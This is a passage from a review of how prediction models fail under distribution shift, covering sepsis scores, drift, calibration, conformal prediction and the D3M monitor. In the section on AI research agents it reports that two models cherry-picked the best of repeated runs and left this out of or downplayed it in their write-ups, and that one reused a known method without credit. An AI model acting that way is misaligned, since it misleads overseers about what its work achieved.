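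Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*) ran the standard version 2, without local fitting, silently over 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in a Boston-area network. Counting each hospitalisation once, they got an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range of the four refitted systems. This suggests that local fitting isn't the main reason for the improvement.

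But they also found that the usual way of measuring accuracy makes the model look better than it is. Each patient gets many scores during a stay, and the usual method keeps only one. For a patient who developed sepsis, it keeps the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, it keeps the highest score of the whole stay. Most of those stays are short (median 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which leaves little time for a false alarm.

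Tuttle and colleagues then tested whether a patient with a high score now will develop sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know. They calculated the AUROC for every hour of the stay, and the average was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six under the usual method.

The refitted models did much better on similar questions. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12. So local fitting may matter a lot for the timing of alerts, even if it matters little for identifying the right patients. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the three teams' methods, though.

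Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, which silences the alert that would have come at the right time. A setting in the alert software can therefore remove much of a model's accuracy, even when the patients and the model stay the same.

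Some patients also get no usable score. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who became septic before the score became reliable. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, and none of the accuracy figures above count them as misses.

### The same model over time

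Refitting a model to a hospital's records accounts for differences between hospitals, but the hospital keeps changing afterward. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT that found the predictive value of Epic's sepsis algorithm had dropped significantly over time.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was an unusually abrupt case. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted version 1's alerts in the weeks around each health system's first COVID-19 patient. On an average day, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 hospital patients (9%) three weeks before that first case and 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) three weeks after. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

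The extra alerts alone don't show that the model was failing on a new disease. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they pointed out that even a correct alert could mislead, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis for bacterial infections.

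Models can also get worse when nothing dramatic happens. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for this in 32 datasets on weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They picked datasets with no abrupt changes and tried four standard types of model on each, from a simple linear regression to a neural network. Each simulated deployment trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, t₀, and tested it on data from dT days later. Their measure was the relative error:

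E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between the prediction and the true value. A relative error of 1 means the model's MSE is the same as on the day it was finished, and 2 means it has doubled.

Performance got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. That figure doesn't measure the size of the declines, which took very different forms. Some models got worse slowly, while others stayed accurate for a year and then failed quite suddenly. In others, the typical error hardly changed but the errors became more spread out, which a user who looked only at the average would have missed. Several models got better and worse with the seasons, including some that predicted waits of under an hour from data with no visible seasonal pattern.

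On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data, and that its true causes lie in the models. Separating ageing from drift seems too strong, because a fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the cases change in some way. The experiment does support the claim that the visible amount of change in the data is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model will lose, since a change that barely affects one model can greatly affect another.

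Regular retraining is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult to decide how much past data to use. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year, but a longer history also includes more outdated examples.

Programs that propose new biomedical hypotheses show a similar decline. In *Dyport*, a benchmark for such programs, every model trained on data up to 2015 performed gradually worse when tested year by year from 2016 to 2022.

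Some models show no decline over several months. Dutta and colleagues calculated the refitted sepsis model's AUROC for each week of a five-and-a-half-month test and found no drift. Simple rules may lose more accuracy than learned models when conditions change. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared the two across the departments of one hospital. Traditional scores with fixed rules were worse at telling patients apart in departments where their inputs were less informative, while the machine-learning models were more stable.

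### Four hospital models that nobody changed

Vela and colleagues simulated deployment with old data, whereas Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in actual use at a large healthcare organisation. One predicts whether an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours, another predicts sepsis, a third helps specialists diagnose outpatients, and the fourth uses features of CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. The study followed each model for 18 to 24 months, and together they made about 1.8 million predictions. The organisation did not retrain the models or adjust their thresholds during that time, so any change in performance had to come from the conditions around them.

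Kopanitsa measured calibration as well as AUROC, using the calibration slope. This compares predicted risks with actual outcomes on the log-odds scale, and should equal 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, patients given a risk of 80% have the event about 73% of the time, and patients given a risk of 5% have it about 11% of the time.

| | AUROC: validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope: validation | First 6 months | Later |
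|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Imaging risk | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four models got worse on both calibration slope and AUROC. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails first, which fits the average over the first three months, when the slope fell by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.11) and AUROC fell by 0.01, with an interval that reached zero. Among the individual models, however, calibration clearly failed first only in those for deterioration and sepsis. The imaging model lost 0.03 of AUROC in its first six months, and ranking was also its main problem later.

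The stable AUROC at Mass General Brigham is a little less reassuring because two of Kopanitsa's models would also have looked nearly unchanged on AUROC after six months, even though the risks they predicted were already inaccurate.

Kopanitsa related each model's calibration slope to several possible causes, on a standardised scale where 0 means no association. Patient demographics had not changed much, and their association with the slope was between −0.03 and −0.06, too close to zero to tell apart from chance. The association was stronger for the share of missing inputs, between −0.21 and −0.42. Late data also went with worse calibration in three of the four models. The models had been trained on complete records, but the records they used after deployment were increasingly incomplete. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory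 results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not finished filling in.

These are associations based on at most 96 data points, because the analysis reduced 1.8 million predictions to one value per model per month. The study has a single author and covers a single organisation, and nobody outside can check the four systems because they are anonymous. The size of the decline may be quite different elsewhere.

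The models may also have lost some calibration because they were useful. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk, nurses treat them early, and only 20 deteriorate. The model now seems to overstate the risk, although it may have been right about what would have happened without treatment. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a model's influence on care can distort later measurements in this way. This explanation would fit the table, where the two models with the largest fall in slope triggered alerts or put patients on a list for review, while the other two only made their results available to doctors. But the effect should appear as soon as staff start using a model, so it wouldn't easily explain a decline that went on for months. Dutta and colleagues' silent test avoided this problem.

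### General-purpose models on unfamiliar work

All of these models are small and do one job. A large language model is trained on far more varied data, so fewer of the cases it encounters should be new to it, but it is much harder to tell which ones are. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often don't disclose their training data. Developers also train these models in several stages with different data. A programming request in an odd format might resemble data from the first stage, in which the model learns from raw text, but not data from the later stage, in which it learns to follow instructions. The model would then have the relevant knowledge but misinterpret the request.

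One way around this is to test models on work that has never been a public benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks regularly done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the researchers marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark performance, met the standard for an employee.

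Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark, which then no longer works as a held-out test. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to mark, while real work requires a model to gather its own context. Comparing a score of 65% on Epoch's tasks with a higher score on a public test doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses on new data, because Epoch's tasks may just be harder. Separating the effect of novelty from that of difficulty would require old and new questions of the same kind.

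An experiment by Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, comes closer to isolating the effect of novelty. They chose a recent discovery that the models could not have read about: Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

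Neither model's method came close to the human result. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for this. Even this gain seems to have come from methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good because some runs do better by chance. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Anyone who read only the write-ups would have thought the work had succeeded.

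Owen and Bye's follow-up tests suggest that the models' unfamiliarity with the method may not fully explain their failure. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and could recall details of it. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after some discouraging experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Knowing the method probably helped Astra, although being a newer model may also have raised its score. The models also had serious difficulty implementing the method even when they knew about it.

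This was one method in one field, so the 15% is weak evidence of how models would do on other discoveries. Performance seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. It presents two case studies as grounds for doubting that they can do open-ended research. A quick, reliable check lets an agent try many approaches and discard the ones that fail, so its first attempt at an unfamiliar problem doesn't have to be right.

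Results like these also go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find fast progress across the abilities that matter for AI research, and add that they are becoming harder to measure.

### Retrieval, tools and checking

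Some researchers think comparing agents with older models is misleading, because an agent can look things up while a sepsis score is limited to what the model learned in training. Wang and colleagues develop this argument most fully.

They start with a limit on what any amount of training can do. Take a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), and let Θ be all the settings that developers could practically reach by adjusting it further. The inputs the model could ever handle are those for which at least one setting in Θ keeps the expected error below some tolerance ε:

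R_ε(Θ) = {x : some θ′ in Θ has expected loss on x of at most ε}

Wang and colleagues argue that some ordinary requests will always lie outside this set. One kind depends on facts missing from the training and adjustment data, such as yesterday's news or a private document. Another needs exact computation, such as multiplying two twenty-digit numbers, which they think neural networks of practical size can't do reliably. A search engine solves the first problem and a calculator solves the second, without changing the model.

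Outside resources add to R_ε(Θ), the set of inputs a model can handle alone. They can only make the set larger, which Wang and colleagues admit is true by construction. In practice, a system with a library that is updated daily can answer more each day, while a fixed model falls further behind. Tools can also help when several things are unfamiliar at once. If a doctor asks about a new drug in an unusual group of patients, an agent can split the question and look up each part.

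This is a strong argument about knowledge, and search probably does remove much of the problem for questions whose answers someone has written down. It is weaker as a prediction of how systems will behave, because having a search tool doesn't ensure that a model uses it when it should. Wang and colleagues require a system to recognise that an input is unfamiliar and in what way, choose a suitable response, use something outside the model, and check the result and try again if it fails, so a system that searches before every answer doesn't qualify. They describe today's techniques as mostly partial versions of this, and they don't claim that search always beats further training.

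The first of those steps is the hardest to rely on. Wang and colleagues note that language models often respond to unknown facts with fluent, confident, wrong answers. If a model doesn't detect the gap in its knowledge, nothing triggers a search. A check helps only if it is independent of the original mistake. Asking a model the same question five times will catch a random slip, but not an error the model makes every time.

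Looking up facts would also not have prevented many of the failures earlier in this section. The vital signs that Kopanitsa's models lacked had often not been recorded yet. A hospital needs its own cases with known outcomes to find the sepsis score at which it should raise an alert, because no reference work lists that score. Owen and Bye's experiment is a small test of the argument for general-purpose models. Their agents could write code and run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and in the last version Fable 5 also had the full text of the paper. Even with this close to perfect retrieval, the result fell short of what the paper's human authors had achieved.

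## Why a failing model gives no warning, and how failure is detected

Search and other tools help only when something signals that an input is unfamiliar. Conventional software often produces this signal itself. For example, a program that expects a number but receives a word usually stops with an error message. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently instead. When a patient is unlike any in its training data, a model still does the same arithmetic and returns a score in the usual format.

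### Why confidence stays high

A classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, first calculates a raw score for each class. It then usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

Here f_k is the score for class k, and K is the number of classes. The probabilities of these K classes always add up to 1, even when none of the classes is right.

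Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits gives a photograph scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities by taking their exponentials, which are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11. The probability of "cat" is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 also give 67%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A picture of an aeroplane that matches all three animals very badly can therefore get the same confidence as an ordinary picture of a cat.

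Larger scores make the classifier more confident even when their proportions stay the same:

| Scores for cat, dog, rabbit | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 20, 10, 0 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.01% |

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this happens in a very common type of neural network. A ReLU network is built from units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones alone. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions.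 The gaps between the scores then keep growing, and the highest probability approaches 100%. The proof works for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have the same linear function in that final region. Training doesn't prevent this, because it adjusts the scores only on the training examples.

A mix-up of units could produce such an input. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has a value about 88 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre. In a logistic regression, like version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, the wrong unit could push the predicted risk close to 0% or 100%. Decision trees, like those in version 2, would treat the impossible value like the highest ones in the training data, so the prediction would be less extreme, but there would still be no warning.

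Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation of overconfidence that does. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate the two, but isn't trained to learn what separates both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane has a feature the network associates with cats, the network may confidently call it a cat.

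Some designs limit a network's confidence on inputs very far from its training data. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, whose response fades with distance from the training examples, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes for such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to a network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence on them. But a patient at another hospital usually differs from the training data in less extreme ways.

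### Calibration under shift

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number, T, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "cat" falls from 67% to 51%. Because T stays fixed when the data changes, confidence may no longer match accuracy on the new data.

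Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested image classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild distortion, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion got stronger. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, worked better under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. With most methods, networks trained to read handwritten digits gave highly confident answers for images from a completely different dataset.

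Recent work on language models finds the same difficulty. Developers usually fit these models to preferences between answers in a later stage of training, which can damage calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) studied four open models chosen because they had gone through this training and were poorly calibrated, so its results don't show how common the problem is. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on one group of languages and tested them on another. Confidence taken from the probabilities of the words in the answer had an ECE of 0.14, and the paper's method reduced this to 0.08.

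Training can help too. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics to give better confidence estimates. Their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, but the paper still calls calibration outside the training domain challenging. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its training method kept an 8-billion-parameter language model well calibrated on question sets it was not trained on. On distorted images, the method had a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of distortion. Most of these language models are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which may be better or worse calibrated.

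### Statistical tests on batches of inputs

If a model's own confidence is unreliable, its operators can instead check whether the data has changed. They need a batch of recent cases, without labels, and a batch kept back from the training source. For a single input such as age, Rabanser and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of old cases with a value of at most z, and F_q(z) is the same share among new cases. If 40% of the old patients were aged 60 or under and only 25% of the new ones are, Z is at least 0.15. The test raises an alarm when Z is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Testing many inputs makes a false alarm more likely, so the usual correction divides the significance level by the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and a 5% level, an alarm requires at least one input with a p-value below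 0.0005.

For images, which have thousands of inputs, Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each case to a few numbers. Running the test on the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall, but they note that this can miss a shift in the inputs, because very different inputs can give the same output. Such tests also miss concept shift. If a hospital changes its definition of sepsis but its patients stay the same, a test on the patients' records will not detect the change.

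Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, ran a similar test on the outputs of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The test detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, but not a switch at two hospitals to a more sensitive troponin test, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks. It also found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

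The number of cases matters just as much. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depended heavily on sample size when COVID-19 appeared in chest X-rays. When a single input is tested at the 5% significance level, Z must exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of cases in each batch. This threshold is 0.27 with 50 cases, so the test can miss a large change, but only 0.019 with 10,000 cases, so a trivial difference in age will trigger an alarm.

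### Out-of-distribution scores for single inputs

A batch test can't identify which patient is unusual. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is. Some detectors treat low confidence, measured by the classifier's highest softmax probability, as a sign of unfamiliarity. Others measure the distance between the input's features (the numbers the network computes just before its final scores) and those of the training examples. Developers set the alarm threshold so that most familiar inputs, often 95%, pass without an alarm.

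Li and colleagues tested 14 image models this way. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on the model's uncertainty also missed more than 60% of outside images on average. If 100 of 10,000 images came from outside, such a detector would flag 495 familiar images and fewer than 40 outside ones, so fewer than one flag in 13 would be correct.

Distance scores fail when the network has never learned the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the distance score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Uncertainty scores raise false alarms on familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a photograph of several objects.

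The usual improvements don't remove the problem. Developers can train a network to be uncertain on a collection of sample outliers, but in Li and colleagues' experiment this reduced accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Ensembles and similar methods measure disagreement caused by limited data, so their signal fades as the training set grows, even though there are still unfamiliar inputs. Larger models do better, but the improvement with size is slow.

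Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is flawed, because uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about where an input came from. This is a convincing argument against relying on such a detector alone, but less convincing against using one as an extra filter that takes little compute, since even a weak detector catches some strange inputs. They also point out that a hospital that buys a new scanner usually wants its model to work on the new images, so a detector that rejects them all would be of little use.

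### Abstention at a confidence threshold

With abstention, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes all other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases. It makes 12 errors in the 600 cases where its confidence is at least 90%, 45 in the 300 where its confidence is between 70% and 90%, and 40 in the remaining 100.

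| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97 | 9.7% |
| 70% | 90% | 57 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

The highest threshold prevents 85 errors, but people then have to handle 400 cases, including 315 that the model would have got right.

These error rates apply only to data like the data used to choose the threshold. If a shift raises the error rate among confident answers from 2% to 20%, the model may still answer 600 cases, but with 120 errors instead of 12. An operator who tracks only the number of referrals would see no change. According to Hein and colleagues, a reject option also fails to catch inputs far from the training data, because the model is confident on them. Abstention probably works better with ensembles, whose confident answers Ovadia and colleagues found to be more accurate than those of most other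 methods. An AI agent that asks before acting depends on the same ability to identify doubtful cases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label. A common version works as follows:

1. Take n labelled cases that the model was not trained on. For each, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
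2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the n results and let q be the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, include every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest result. If the new case comes from the same source, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. A hospital could pass a case to a doctor whenever the set contains more than one label, or none.

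The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old cases and the new one is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that the guarantee is only an average and need not hold for each subgroup. Suppose the sets contain the right label for 95% of emergency patients and 45% of intensive-care patients. At a hospital with 90% emergency patients and 10% intensive-care patients, the overall figure is 90%. At a hospital with 40% emergency patients and 60% intensive-care patients, it is 65%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) likewise explains that q comes out too low if easy cases are overrepresented in the calibration data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) broke the guarantee just by changing the mix of diseases in a test set.

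*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) offers a partial remedy, which is to give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new population. This restores the guarantee if one knows how much more or less common each input has become, but in practice one has to estimate this from many unlabelled cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls known covariate shift a somewhat restricted case. The weights also do not correct for concept shift.

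*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows that the method can fail without warning. Eniolade fitted five models to data from an Indian hospital to detect chronic kidney disease, aiming for sets of possible labels that contained the right one for 90% of patients. On held-out patients from that hospital, the sets contained the right label 80% to 98% of the time, but on 97 patients from Boston they did so only 21% to 25% of the time. One model, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient exactly one label and was right for 23.7% of them. The same share had the disease, so the model had probably labelled everyone as sick. A rule that referred patients with more than one possible label would have referred nobody. The test was unusually harsh, because the Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs and Eniolade filled them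 in with typical values from the Indian patients.

### Late labels and harmless shifts

The most direct way to detect failure is to compare predictions with what happened. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents a test that updates its estimate of a model's performance as labels arrive and raises an alarm when performance is significantly worse than in training. The test separated harmful shifts from harmless ones well in experiments, but it needs true labels, though they can arrive late.

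If a model predicts death within two weeks, its operators have to wait up to two weeks to find out whether each prediction was right. Subasri and colleagues consider it impractical to wait until such a model's performance has measurably declined before updating it. Rare outcomes make the wait longer. A hospital with one septic patient a day has 30 after a month, and a sensitivity estimate of 82% from 30 patients has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

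*TRIAGE* therefore recommends monitoring substitute measures, such as the distribution of predicted risks, and periodically revalidating the model on new patients. The number of missing inputs, which Kopanitsa linked to worsening calibration, can also be monitored without labels. But a change in a substitute measure doesn't show that the model has become less accurate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on inputs can be too sensitive because they don't account for the model's performance.

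In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated their prediction sets on the next six months and tested them on later data. All eight tasks went through the same pandemic disruption, but the share of prediction sets containing the right label fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points. Standard drift tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no correlation with the size of the drop (0.19 at most).

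Operators can't use an alarm that goes off for every shift in the data to tell which shifts are harmful. If one shift in ten is harmful, nine alarms in ten are for harmless shifts. Operators then have to investigate every alarm or, more likely, start ignoring them.

Lee instead suggests checking before deployment how heavily a model relies on its most important input. That reliance correlated strongly with the later damage (0.83). The model that lost 77 points got 54% of its feature importance from one input. But another model got 43% from one input and lost only 0.1 points, and the correlation was much weaker for neural networks and random forests. The check seems most useful as a warning for boosted trees, the type of model in Lee's main experiment.

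### D3M and disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a method that tries to detect only the harmful shifts, before any labels arrive. D3M uses underspecification. If models that fit the training data equally well disagree much more on new cases than on old ones, the training data probably doesn't settle the answers to the new cases, and the deployed model may be wrong about them.

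An earlier method, Detectron, used the same idea. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes it as training a second model to disagree with the deployed one as much as possible on the new data, and raising an alarm if they disagree significantly more than expected on data from the original source. Unlike D3M, Detectron requires keeping the training data after deployment, which may be private medical records, and training a model for every check.

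In the method's first step, during training, the last layer of the network produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. The deployed model uses the average prediction, while random samples from the distribution act as slightly different models that are also plausible.

The second step measures normal disagreement. D3M draws m held-out cases from the training source, without their labels, and samples 5,000 sets of predictions for them. For each set k, it calculates the share of cases on which the sampled prediction ŷ differs from the deployed model's prediction ȳ, and it keeps the highest share:

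φ = max over k of (number of cases where ŷ_k ≠ ȳ) / m

Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large φ normally gets. After deployment, D3M calculates φ for a batch of m new cases and raises an alarm if φ falls in the top fraction α of the normal values. For example, if α = 0.10 and 90% of the normal values are below 0.18, a new batch with φ = 0.27 raises an alarm. With this α, about 10% of batches should cause a false alarm when nothing has changed.

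Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of the method that searches every model with a low enough training error instead of sampling models. The proofs cover yes-or-no predictions under covariate shift, with no concept shift. If no plausible model disagrees with the deployed one more on new cases than on old ones, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If some plausible model disagrees more on new cases, and the highest disagreement rate among plausible models is also higher than on old cases, a large enough batch of new cases will almost certainly reveal the change. The batch can be smaller when the shift is worse.

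The method also can't detect a failure when plausible models already disagree so much on familiar data that a new disagreement doesn't raise the maximum. The detection rate is then about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely.

Disagreement is a weaker sign of actual errors than it seems. If accuracy falls and the true labelling rule hasn't changed, some plausible model (the true rule itself, if it is in the class) must disagree more with the deployed one. To prove the reverse, that a rise in disagreement means accuracy has fallen, the rise must be at least 2κ plus an error term, where κ is an upper limit on how far the old and new input distributions differ. But the rise can never exceed κ, so the condition can't be met when there is a shift. An alarm is therefore good evidence that the training data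 doesn't settle the new cases, but only indirect evidence that the model is getting them wrong.

The alarm can also miss a failing model. In the coloured-digits example, only a model that follows colour gets a training error as low as 10%, so no plausible model would disagree with it. The alarm would stay silent while accuracy fell from 90% to 10%. The theorems exclude this case because it is concept shift, meaning that the same digit in the same colour now usually has a different label.

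Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models are known to get worse. The table shows the share of harmful shifts that D3M detected.

| | 10 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% |
| Photographs, newly collected | 40% | 74% | 99% |
| Tissue images, another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% |

With 50 cases, Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96%, so D3M is more convenient but somewhat less sensitive on two of the three datasets. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart data at that sample size. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and the figures include only those runs. A hospital that ran the procedure once might do worse, although it could check the false-alarm rate before relying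 on the monitor, as they suggest.

The hospital test used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues first trained a model on older records and monitored it on half-year batches from 2018 onwards. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other methods. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the other methods detected the shift. Such an extreme change in age is easy to detect, so D3M's advantage in this test was that it raised fewer false alarms while the model still worked.

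### Alarms that nobody answers

A drift alarm doesn't correct the model, so someone has to act on it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log D3M's alarms and have data stewards or a governance committee review them periodically. The reviewers could then order a closer audit, retrain the model or test a replacement in the background. *TRIAGE* likewise calls for defined accountability and set triggers for corrective action. Hospitals have little experience to draw on. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a few recent reports of monitoring systems in actual operation.

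Investigating alarms takes considerable work even when nothing is wrong. At a 10% false-alarm rate, one weekly check produces about five false alarms a year, so a hospital that runs one on each of its 40 models would get about 200. If nobody has time to investigate them, the real alarms will go unexamined along with the false ones.

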